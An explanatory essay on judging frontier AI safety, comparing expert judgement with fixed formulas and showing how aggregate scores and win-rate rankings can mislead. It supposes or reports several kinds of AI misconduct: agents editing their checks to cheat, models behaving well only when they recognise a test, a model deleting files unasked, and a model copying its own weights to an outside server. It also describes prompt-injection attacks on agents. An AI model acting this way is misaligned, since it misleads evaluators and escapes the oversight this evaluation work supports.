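# Expert Judgement and Aggregated Benchmark Scores in Assessing the Safety of Frontier AI Models

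## What it means to judge a frontier model safe

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current AI can do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their new models for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. The results range from exam-style scores and refusal rates to a biologist's notes from a week of trying to get help with a pathogen. A safety judgement is an overall verdict, based on these results, on whether a model's risk is acceptable for a given use or release. People disagree about how to reach that verdict, and in particular about whether a formula could produce it or whether experts need to weigh the evidence as a whole.

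The word "acceptable" matters in that definition because no set of tests can show that a model will do no harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the name change, admits that the science was too young for outside testers to certify a system as "safe". They could instead offer a snapshot of its abilities and weak points.

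### The decision

Broadly, the developer can release the model, hold it back, or release it with restrictions, such as fewer customers or extra filters on its inputs and outputs. A mistaken release is easier to undo if the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off. It cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published for anyone to download.

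Several large developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangers they test for, which thresholds they set and who decides. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a typical threshold in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025): the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

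A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes OpenAI's framework, which has two levels for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches the "high" level needs robust safeguards before release. One that reaches "critical" needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### The evidence

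A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it well. The quickest way to test one is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run the same way on different models. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for instance, consists of questions about knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security. Other capability tests are more like real work. AISI sets "capture the flag" challenges for AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. The agent has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, and a program can score the result. Human uplift studies are slower and more expensive. In these, people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, and testers compare them with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

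Capability results have two persistent problems. The first is saturation, which happens when models score so high on a test that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule out a danger. If the last four models all answered nearly every biology question correctly, a near-perfect score from a fifth gives almost no information about whether that model is more dangerous. Developers respond by writing harder tests, which then saturate too. The second problem is that testers may fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. According to Samadi, OpenAI therefore treats the capabilities it can elicit in one round of testing as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better way to prompt or equip the same model.

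Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Testers can measure it by, for example, giving a coding agent a task it cannot finish, letting it edit the checks that decide whether it has finished, and counting how often it cheats. A capability test would be uninformative here, because almost any good coding model can edit the checks. Testers push a model as hard as they can to measure capability, but as little as possible to measure propensity. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers assess whether models are able to deceive and to undermine human control. These assessments measure capability, though they are easy to mistake for propensity tests. Finding out whether a model does these things unprompted requires separate evidence.

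A safeguard is a measure around or inside a model that prevents harmful use or action, such as refusal training, filters or monitoring. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6's safeguards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a malicious instruction in a web page or file that the agent reads on a user's behalf. The tests, which Samadi discusses, measured how often such attacks succeeded in coding, general computer use and web browsing, with the safeguards on and off. A low success rate still needs scrutiny. Google DeepMind found that tests with ready-made attacks can create false confidence, because a real attacker adapts the attack to the defence.

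In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make the model do harm. Some of AISI's testers worked through defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, while others started from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and explored how far the model could take it. Red-teaming examines a model in more depth than a benchmark does, but it is expensive and covers less ground. Testers also usually try each scenario only once, so their results are closer to a description of what they saw than to a rate.

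The remaining evidence comes from use. A developer's staff often work with a model before the public does, and an engineer might report that it twice deleted files nobody had asked it to touch. Incidents outside the company provide similar evidence, such as when a stranger persuades an AI customer-service agent to send out private records. Nobody designed these as tests, so there is no fixed set of tasks and often no count of the times when nothing went wrong. An incident before a release will also usually have involved an earlier model. However, this is the only evidence here that comes from real conditions, and the Frontier Model Forum expects observing earlier models in use to provide information about risks and how well safeguards work.

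An indicator is one separately measured quantity that bears on safety, such as a refusal rate or a test score. Benchmark scores and attack-success rates are already indicators, but anyone who wants to put the red-teamer's account or the engineer's story about the files into a formula must first give it a number. Developers publish much of this material in a system card, the document in which they report a model's test results and their safety conclusions. The card necessarily condenses the internal record, but Samadi argues that a reader should at least be able to trace the steps from test to result, from result to threshold, and from there to the judgement about the remaining risk.

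### Collecting evidence and combining it

Psychologists have a useful distinction for this problem, which comes from a long dispute over whether clinicians or formulas better predict how people will behave. Paul Meehl, who started the dispute, compared the two at the point where someone combines the data into a prediction. Jack Sawyer argued in 1966 that this left out how the data are collected, and that a clinician's skill may lie in noticing things. *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (Pederson, 1974) sets out the scheme, which classifies both collection and combination as mechanical or clinical. Collection is mechanical when rules set beforehand leave no room for judgement, as with a standard test, and clinical when it rests on judgement, as with an interview. Combination is mechanical when an equation or scoring system produces the prediction, and clinical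 when a skilled person weighs the data.

Crossing the two steps gives four cases. The AI examples below are illustrations, apart from the one about OpenAI.

| Collection | Combination | Sawyer's name | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Mechanical | Pure statistical | A program scores the model on six biology benchmarks, and the model passes if it scores below an already released model on all six. |
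| Judged | Mechanical | Trait ratings | Ten red-teamers each rate the model's help with an attack from 1 to 5, and the developer holds the model back if the average exceeds 3. |
| Mechanical | Judged | Profile interpretation | OpenAI compiles results from scalable tests, with notes on how to read them, for its Safety Advisory Group. The decision on whether a model has reached a threshold is a holistic judgement. |
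| Judged | Judged | Pure clinical | A panel of biologists works with the model for a week, talks it over and tells the company whether to release. |

Sawyer also had a third row, for cases where someone collects data in both ways. Most real release decisions belong there, because the evidence includes both benchmark scores and red-team accounts. He also allowed for intermediate cases, which are common in AI testing. For example, AISI's automated marking of open-ended answers looks mechanical but involves a good deal of judgement. A language model does the marking, but domain experts wrote the marking guide, and human experts' scores are used to calibrate the model.

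People tend to overlook the second row of the table. Mechanical combination uses a rule fixed in advance, so that the same inputs always give the same verdict. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, stress that those inputs can be subjective ratings. Their example is the Apgar score for newborn babies. Someone rates the baby's heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour as 0, 1 or 2 each, and the total replaces an overall impression. So a person can favour mechanical combination without wanting to get rid of the experts. Meijer and colleagues keep them, chiefly to choose which information is worth having.

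Holistic judgement is an expert's overall verdict, reached by weighing all the evidence together without a fixed formula. It need not be a gut feeling. A verdict is still holistic if the expert weighed the evidence in their head, even if they wrote forty pages of careful reasons for it.

The dispute about frontier models is mainly about this second step. Hardly anyone wants to abandon benchmarks or red-teaming, but the same results can support different verdicts. When OpenAI tested how persuasive its 2024 model GPT-4o was, speech rated as low risk and text as just barely medium, under thresholds OpenAI had registered beforehand. The system card's headline rating was "medium", as Samadi recounts, which is the result of taking the worse of the two ratings. Some ways of averaging them might have given "low".

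The psychologist Robert Holt objected in 1970 that the two steps in Sawyer's scheme are not perfectly separable. In Pederson's summary, Holt held that judgement enters everywhere, including the choice of what to predict and which instruments to measure it with. This seems right, and it applies to AI. AISI planned its testing in tiers: automated tests first, then one or two weeks of partly manual work if those turned up something concerning, then several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps uplift studies. Although this resembles a rule, someone still has to decide what counts as concerning. In the longer term, AISI aimed to define in advance which results would put a model over each threshold. Anthropic says in the third version of its own framework that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will settle the matter, and asks for a strong written argument instead.

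### A model, a system or a company

A safety verdict must also specify what is being judged. "Is it safe?" can refer to at least three things, including the model by itself and the deployed system, meaning the model together with its filters, monitoring and limits on access. A later Frontier Model Forum report on third-party assessment describes two stages that separate the model from the deployed system. Developers first assess whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the planned use.

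The two answers can easily differ, since a model may know enough to help a would-be poisoner while the public product, with its filters, almost never does. Samadi warns that someone who reads only the results with safeguards on may credit the model with safety that comes from the safeguards. The difference matters in practice if the weights leak or the developer publishes them, because the outer filters are not part of the weights. For this reason, some tests examine the model without its safeguards. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that novices lack and would need for an attack, such as laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model supplies it. If it does not, novices would still face that obstacle even if the model were widely available.

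A verdict on a company concerns its conduct: whether the people who assess a model are separate from those who build it, who is accountable for the decision, and whether anyone acts on the results of monitoring. A careful company can still build a dangerous model, and a model from a careless company may be too weak to do much damage. But the verdict on a system depends on the verdict on the company more than it may appear to, because a safeguard protects people only while the company keeps it running.

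### Three positions

Supporters of a fixed rule want the developer to decide in advance how to combine the results, and then accept the rule's verdict. Supporters of holistic judgement want experts to weigh everything together, including what no score captures, and reach the verdict themselves. Supporters of structured judgement want experts to rate a set list of factors separately, then reach an overall verdict without a formula.

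## The case for combining evidence by a fixed rule

Supporters of a fixed rule can point to research going back to the 1950s, almost none of it about AI. Psychologists have given experts and formulas the same information, usually about a person, and checked which predictions came true. The formulas have mostly matched or beaten the experts.

### What the comparisons found

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The outcomes predicted ranged from academic success to violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Ten years after the book, Meehl could find only one study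 that favoured the clinicians, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed that one.

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, sets two conditions for a fair comparison between experts and a formula. Both predictions must be based on the same data, and the formula must be tested on new cases, because a formula always looks good on the cases used to build it. By 1989 researchers had run nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences, and in virtually all of them the formula equalled or surpassed the experts. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) reached much the same conclusion from 136 studies.

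The advantage is smaller than these counts suggest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, so formulas often did no better than experts but rarely did much worse.

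Hiring and university admissions resemble AI testing in that selectors usually have a mix of test scores, interviews and exercises. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of such decisions. Each study compared a formula's predictions and experts' predictions against the same kind of outcome. The formula never used information that the experts lacked, and in many of the studies the experts had more. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

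| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing the degree | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts'. The other rows are weaker evidence. In the last row, the experts' figure is based on only 161 students, and for two of the five outcomes the formula's lead disappeared when Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for overfitting. In one study in the set, faculty members who rated 38 students beat the formula by .74 to .54.

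### Why rules win

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, offers the explanation that experts are good at choosing what information to look at and coding it, but bad at combining it. His best example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a set of features and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But the features the doctors had coded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them by regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict an outcome.

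Expert judgement goes wrong partly because it is inconsistent. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the title word to mean unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. They had underwriters at an insurance company independently set premiums for the same realistic customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, so if one underwriter quoted $9,500, another might well quote $16,700. It was possible to see that this was a problem without knowing the correct premium.

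People also judge the same case differently when they see it twice. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed that this inconsistency makes their judgements less accurate. He had 29 clinicians judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. He then modelled each clinician with a regression that weighted the scores to best reproduce that clinician's own judgements, without using the true diagnoses. The model's predictions were more accurate than the clinician's judgements in 26 of the 29 comparisons. The models also did better when Goldberg built them on a small set of cases and compared them with the clinicians on new ones. The average gain was small, with the correlation between judgement and diagnosis rising from .28 to .31.

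It may seem odd that a copy can beat the original. The lens model, a framework from the psychology of judgement that Kuncel and colleagues use, explains how. It has four quantities:

- *R*ₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome from the available indicators.
- *G* is how closely the judge's usual way of weighing the indicators agrees with that formula.
- *R*ₛ is how consistently the judge sticks to that usual way.
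- *C* is how much the judge knows that a linear formula leaves out.

The judge's accuracy is then

*G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

A model of the judge applies the same weights every time, so its accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ. Suppose that *G* is 0.8, *R*ₑ is 0.5 and *R*ₛ is 0.7. If the judge has no extra knowledge, the judge's accuracy is 0.28 and the model's is 0.40. The judge would need a *C* of about 0.2 to match the model. Kuncel and colleagues report that earlier research found *C* to be zero or very close to it. The experts' departures from their own habits are therefore mostly noise and contain little insight.

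Dawes then asked whether the judges' weights were worth copying at all. He and Bernard Corrigan took the data from several such studies and generated 10,000 formulas for each, with random weights. They fixed only the signs, so that each indicator counted in the direction that common sense suggested. They also tried giving every indicator the same weight. The results are again correlations with the true outcome:

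| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

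Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, so the judges' weights were useful only for getting the directions right. Equal weights did better than both, and beat fitted weights in three rows out of four. The exception was Goldberg's data, which had by far the most cases. Fitted weights partly reflect accidents in the sample, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 cases per indicator before they outperform equal ones. Exact weights also matter less than one might expect. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated and on the same scale, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at .80.

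Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians beat the equal-weights formula, and none beat the fitted one. Dawes often heard the objection that these were the wrong experts, and he replied that nobody had ever produced the right ones.

He knew of one published exception, in which the judges did better than the models of them. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and the models of them about 72%. Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, and most of the models then beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, correctly classified 80% of the firms. These results favour formulas, but they also show that whether a model beats an officer can depend on how its maker scales the inputs.

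### Overriding the rule

Meehl himself described the standard exception to following the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor says the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the formula. A broken leg is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula, but it is easy to verify and would keep him at home.

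People see reasons to make an exception to a formula too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula make more wrong changes than right ones. One study they discuss, by Dano Leli and Susan Filskov, concerned the diagnosis of progressive brain dysfunction. A formula classified 83% of new cases correctly, while experienced clinicians with the same data classified 58% correctly. Experienced clinicians who also saw the formula's answer reached 75%, which was better than working without it but worse than always following it.

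Institutions have been reluctant to accept this. In 1979 Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula in admissions, all of them only to screen applicants before people made the final choice. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who did better. A formula's mistakes are easier to notice than a clinician's because the formula will occasionally do something that no human would. Dawes suggested that clinicians keep records of their own predictions to find out how often they are wrong.

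In AI testing, the equivalent of a broken leg might be a log showing that a model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server during a routine coding task. A formula that combines benchmark scores and refusal rates would leave this out, and ignoring the log would be absurd. A red-teamer's uneasy feeling after a week with the model is a much weaker reason to override the formula. The feeling may be right, but this kind of impression made the clinicians' results worse.

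The research on overrides mostly treats errors in the two directions as equally bad, but a developer need not. It could let experts hold back a model that the rule passes, but forbid them to release one that the rule blocks. A wrong override would then delay a release and lose revenue, but would not put a dangerous model into use. Clinicians readily find exceptions to rules, so the developer should expect quite a few unnecessary delays.

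How well this works depends on how rare the exceptions are. Each generation of models may do things that earlier ones could not, and that the rule's writers cannot list in advance. If every second model does something unexpected that the formula doesn't cover, the experts will in effect be making the decisions again.

### Missing outcomes

In all of these contests, somebody could eventually check the answer, because the students got their grades and the firms went bankrupt or survived. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI models. By Dawes's ratio, a developer fitting weights to ten indicators would need 150 to 200 models with known outcomes. Even that many models would not help if none had caused a catastrophe, because nothing can correlate with an outcome that never varies.

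This rules out fitted weights for catastrophic risk, but not all formulas, since equal weights need no outcome data. They need only a list of relevant indicators and whether each one suggests higher or lower risk. Dawes discussed a similar problem in graduate admissions. A school would like to admit students who will have fulfilling professional lives, but nobody can define that precisely, and measuring it would take at least 20 years. The school still has good reason to think that ability and past achievement help. Dawes saw no reason to rely on unaided intuition just because the outcome could not be readily measured.

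His main example is a dispute about police ammunition. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties and minority groups objected that these caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for one bullet or another. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman split the problem in two. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, and the answers were to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three criteria. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the standard bullet and was less likely to cause serious injury. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

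This is the closest precedent for AI in the research, because it involved technical experts and a dispute about values, with no outcome data for fitting the weights. But the choice of weights mattered little, since any sensible weights would have led to one of the same eight bullets. Every other bullet had a rival that was at least as good on both stopping power and risk of harm, and better on at least one. The evidence of success is also that everyone accepted the result, not that fewer people died.

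A bigger difference is that Denver had to buy some bullet, whereas a developer does not have to release any model. Dawes defended his use of correlations by arguing that most social choices involve picking the best of several alternatives, which requires only a good ranking. A release decision is usually about one model and depends on whether its risk is acceptable. Equal weights can rank that model as riskier than its predecessor, but they do not show whether either is safe enough.

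A developer could base the cut-off on experience, for example by blocking any model that ranks above the riskiest one already in use without serious harm. That seems reasonable for a small or cheap model. But a frontier model is often more capable than anything before it, so this rule would block many of the releases that people argue about. A developer that sets the cut-off any higher has to justify it on grounds other than past use.

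### Whether the directions are known

Equal weights also depend on Dawes's condition that a higher value on an indicator should predict more of the outcome, whatever the values of the other indicators. This is doubtful for some AI indicators. Better coding skill makes a model more useful to a computer criminal, but it may also make the model less likely to delete a customer's files by accident. Giving each danger its own formula can fix this. For example, if the danger is a novice making a biological weapon, a model that helps more with laboratory problems clearly poses more risk.

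A fixed rule is harder to apply to tests of propensity. Normally, a model that cheats less often in tests should count as safer. But a capable model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), in which case a low rate of cheating does not show that it is safe. Kuncel and colleagues point out that linear formulas still work after large changes in the true weights unless a weight changes sign, and they say nobody has ever observed such a change in the literature on hiring. AI developers cannot assume that the signs will stay the same, because one could change without anyone noticing.

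Adding scores may work well even though real dangers do not simply add up. A model with both dangerous knowledge and weak safeguards is worse than either would suggest separately, which suggests multiplying as well as adding. Dawes cites an experiment on a similar problem, in which subjects estimated the values of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The true value was a sum of products of these three quantities. Adding the three with equal weights gave a correlation of .97 with the true value, while the subjects averaged .84. But a formula can correlate highly with the true value across the whole range of cases and still badly misjudge a few extreme ones, which matter most in a release decision.

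Duplication among the indicators is another limit. Dawes gives the formula for how well an equal-weights sum predicts. If there are *M* indicators on the same scale, each with a correlation of *r* with the outcome, and they correlate with each other at *q* on average, then the sum correlates with the outcome at

*M* · *r* / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1) · *q*).

If four indicators each correlate .3 with the outcome, their combined score correlates about .47 with it when the indicators correlate .2 with one another, but only about .33 when they correlate .8. A developer therefore gains little by adding up several biology benchmarks if they all mainly measure general capability. Adding one different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, would help more.

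### When to trust intuition, and when to trust a rule

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuitions were very good, such as fire commanders. They agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had a chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for instance, could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but they had seen many babies and soon found out which of them were ill.

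An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, yet he still felt sure about the next candidate.

People who judge whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe have had no such practice, and experience after release may not teach them much either. If experts fear a model, add strong filters and then see no disaster, they cannot easily tell whether the filters worked or the model was harmless. Dawes gave a similar everyday example of a waiter who expects a poor tip, gives worse service, gets the poor tip and concludes that he is a good judge of customers.

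This weakens the case for rules as well as the case for experts. In the lens model, a formula's accuracy depends on *R*ₑ, the strength of the link between the indicators and the outcome. Nobody knows what *R*ₑ is for AI catastrophes. A consistent rule will do well if it is high, but will be useless if it is near zero. A rule with a mistaken premise would also make the same mistake about every model, whereas disagreement among noisy experts would give some warning. A low *R*ₑ also leaves more room for *C*, the expert's extra knowledge, although it is hard to see how anyone would have acquired that knowledge without feedback.

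It may be more useful to apply the two conditions to parts of the verdict. A biologist who has watched hundreds of experiments fail knows which steps beginners get wrong, and a security tester finds out within minutes whether an attack has worked. Both can judge from experience how much a model helps with a particular step, but they have no experience of turning such judgements into a probability of catastrophe. This favours the method that worked for the Hodgkin's biopsies, in which experts coded the biopsies and a formula combined the codings. However, Einhorn could check his formula against how long the patients lived, and a formula for the probability of catastrophe can't be checked in the same way.

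Two parts of the case for rules can be tested now. One is noise, which can be measured without knowing the correct verdict, just as the insurance audit did not require knowing the correct premium. A developer could give the same file of test results to several panels that do not confer, and see how often they reach the same verdict. If they nearly always agree, a formula has little noise to remove. If they differ as much as the underwriters did, a model's release depends partly on who happened to sit on the panel. A formula would remove that dependence, although averaging the panels' ratings would also reduce it.

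The other is accuracy on lesser harms. Some of these, such as outsiders defeating a model's filters within a month of release, happen often enough to count. A developer could have its experts and an equal-weights formula both predict them from the same pre-release results, and record which was more accurate. The more accurate method might still be wrong about catastrophes, but this would at least be a comparison of the kind Meehl reviewed, with AI models as the cases.

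## How separate scores are combined into one number

An aggregate score, or index, combines several indicators into one number using a stated formula. Its designers choose the indicators, put them on a common scale, weight them and combine them. Each step can change which model looks safest. The result also depends heavily on whether the formula allows compensation, where a good score on one indicator offsets a bad score on another.

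### Choosing the indicators

Index makers usually start with a list of risks and look for tests of each. *HELM Safety* (2024), a public leaderboard from the Stanford research centre CRFM, took its list from developers' acceptable-use policies: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. It uses five benchmarks to test for different failures, including social bias and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusal training.

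None of the five indicators measures how well a model can break into a computer network, so a new model could be much better at this than an earlier one and still get the same score. Leaving out an indicator has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, but is harder to notice because a missing indicator does not appear in the list of weights.

Some information is already lost before scores are combined. As Reynolds (2026) points out in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, a test that records only "refused" or "answered" cannot show whether the model was safe, over-cautious, unable to help or confused about the instruction. No formula for combining scores can recover this information or fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

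### Putting the scores on a common scale

Safety scores can differ in direction and units. A high refusal rate on harmful requests is good, a high attack-success rate is bad, and a red-teamer's rating may run from 1 to 5. Direction is simple to reverse, so an attack-success rate of 8% becomes a score of 92, but different units are harder to reconcile. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that averaging presupposes metrics of the same kind, although well-known language benchmarks average quite different ones.

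Even two percentages may not be comparable. Suppose model P refuses 98% of harmful requests and resists 60% of prompt injections, while model Q scores 94% and 80%. The plain averages are 79 for P and 87 for Q. A common alternative is to rescale each indicator so that the worst model in the table gets 0 and the best gets 100. If the table also contains a model R with scores of 96% and 0%, P's rescaled scores are 100 and 75, and Q's are 0 and 100. P now leads by an average of 87.5 to 50, because rescaling has turned a four-point gap in refusals into a hundred-point gap. If R had scored 50% and 70% instead, Q would lead by about 96 to 50, even though P's and Q's original scores are the same in both cases.

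Averaging plain percentages avoids this problem, but the indicator with the widest spread then dominates the result. If every model refuses between 97% and 99% of harmful requests and resists between 20% and 90% of prompt injections, the average ranks the models almost entirely by their resistance to prompt injection. The equal weights that did so well in Dawes's comparisons were applied to indicators already on the same scale.

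Percentage scores also give equal differences equal weight. Reducing successful attacks from 2% to 1% halves the number that get through but adds only one point to the score, the same as reducing them from 50% to 49%.

A combined score would be more useful for release decisions if its scale did not depend on the other models in the table. A score of 100 could mean that a model helps a novice with a dangerous task no more than an internet search does, and a score of 0 that the novice can complete the task with the model's help. Placing a model between these two points would still require uplift studies or expert judgement.

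### Weighting and combining

Suppose that each indicator *x* now runs from 0 to 100, with higher being safer, and that the weights *w* add up to 1. Three common formulas are:

- the weighted arithmetic mean, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ
- the weighted geometric mean, *x*₁^*w*₁ · *x*₂^*w*₂ · … · *x*ₙ^*w*ₙ
- the minimum, min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Three imaginary models illustrate how they differ. The four indicators measure, in order, how reliably each model refuses to help with fraud, harassment, privacy violations and biological weapons. The first three result columns use equal weights where weights apply.

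| Model | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Arithmetic, weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | Arithmetic, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 95, 95, 15 | 75 | 59.9 | 15 | 87 | 63 |
| B | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 90, 90, 60, 60 | 75 | 73.5 | 60 | 78 | 72 |

The three models are equally safe by the plain average, although A helps with biological weapons most of the time. An arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, meaning that gains on other indicators can offset any loss on one, at a rate set by the weights. If fraud has a weight of 0.3 and biological weapons a weight of 0.1, one extra point on fraud makes up for three lost points on biological weapons. Anyone who sets the weights should therefore ask whether they would accept that trade, which is a more precise question than how important each risk is.

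In the last two columns, A is the safest of the three under one set of weights and the least safe under the other. Nobody has the outcome data to settle which set is right for catastrophic harm. Weighting every dimension equally, as in the overall grade that EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page describes, still involves a choice, because the effect of equal weights depends on how the list is divided. If biological weapons were split into two indicators, one for making a pathogen and one for spreading it, their share of the total would rise from a quarter to two-fifths.

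A geometric mean limits how far high scores on some indicators can make up for a low score on another. The effect of a gain depends on its proportional size, so at A's current scores a one-point gain on biological weapons raises the result about as much as a six-point gain on fraud. Even with perfect scores on the three indicators other than biological weapons, A would reach only 62, well short of B. A score of zero on any indicator makes the result zero.

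With the minimum, a high score on one test cannot make up for a low score on another. OpenAI used such a rule when it gave GPT-4o the worse of its two persuasion ratings. The minimum suits dangers that are each serious enough to block a release, but it ignores everything except the worst result, so a model with scores of 75, 100, 100 and 100 would tie with B. It is also sensitive to noise, because one unlucky test can decide the result, and this becomes more likely as a developer adds tests.

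A rule can also combine these ideas, for example by requiring at least 50 on every indicator and an average of at least 70. B and C would pass and A would fail. The choice of formula affects how two models rank only when each does better than the other on some indicator. If one does at least as well on every indicator, as with the Denver bullets that had a better rival, all of these formulas rank it at least as high.

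### Ranking models by wins

Some leaderboards avoid the problem of scales by using only the order of the models on each test. They usually calculate a mean win rate:

win rate of model *i* = the average, over all other models *j*, of the share of tests on which *i* beats *j*.

Win rates ignore the size of every gap. In the example above, A beats B on three of the four indicators and C on three, so its win rate is 0.75, while B and C get 0.375 each. A would clearly rank first, because losing by 60 points on biological weapons counts the same as losing by half a point.

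Win rates have another odd property. Suppose that model X beats Y and Y beats Z on three tests, while on two other tests Y beats Z and Z beats X. X leads Y by three tests to two. With all three models in the table, the win rates are:

| Model | Share of tests won against X | Against Y | Against Z | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

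Y now ranks above X because Y beats Z on every test. A developer might have Y as its current model and X as its new one, and release a new model only if it ranks as safer than the current one. X would then pass if the table left out Z, but fail if the table included it.

This reversal is an example of a general result. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining voters' rankings has some such flaw. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to AI by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tests and three models, no rule that uses only rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

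- The rule gives an overall ranking for every possible pattern of results.
- If one model beats another on every test, it also ranks higher overall.
- No single test determines the overall order regardless of the others.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two, and not on which other models are in the table.

Win rates violate the last condition. Comparing each pair of models by which one wins on most tests satisfies it, but may produce no overall ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Stanford's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It compares three models on accuracy, speed and brevity on the formal logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

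They found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects when they tried different sets of three measures. They also ranked 15 models by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity, and then added one more model. In 44 subjects, this changed the order of some of the original models. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2, the least accurate model, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus.

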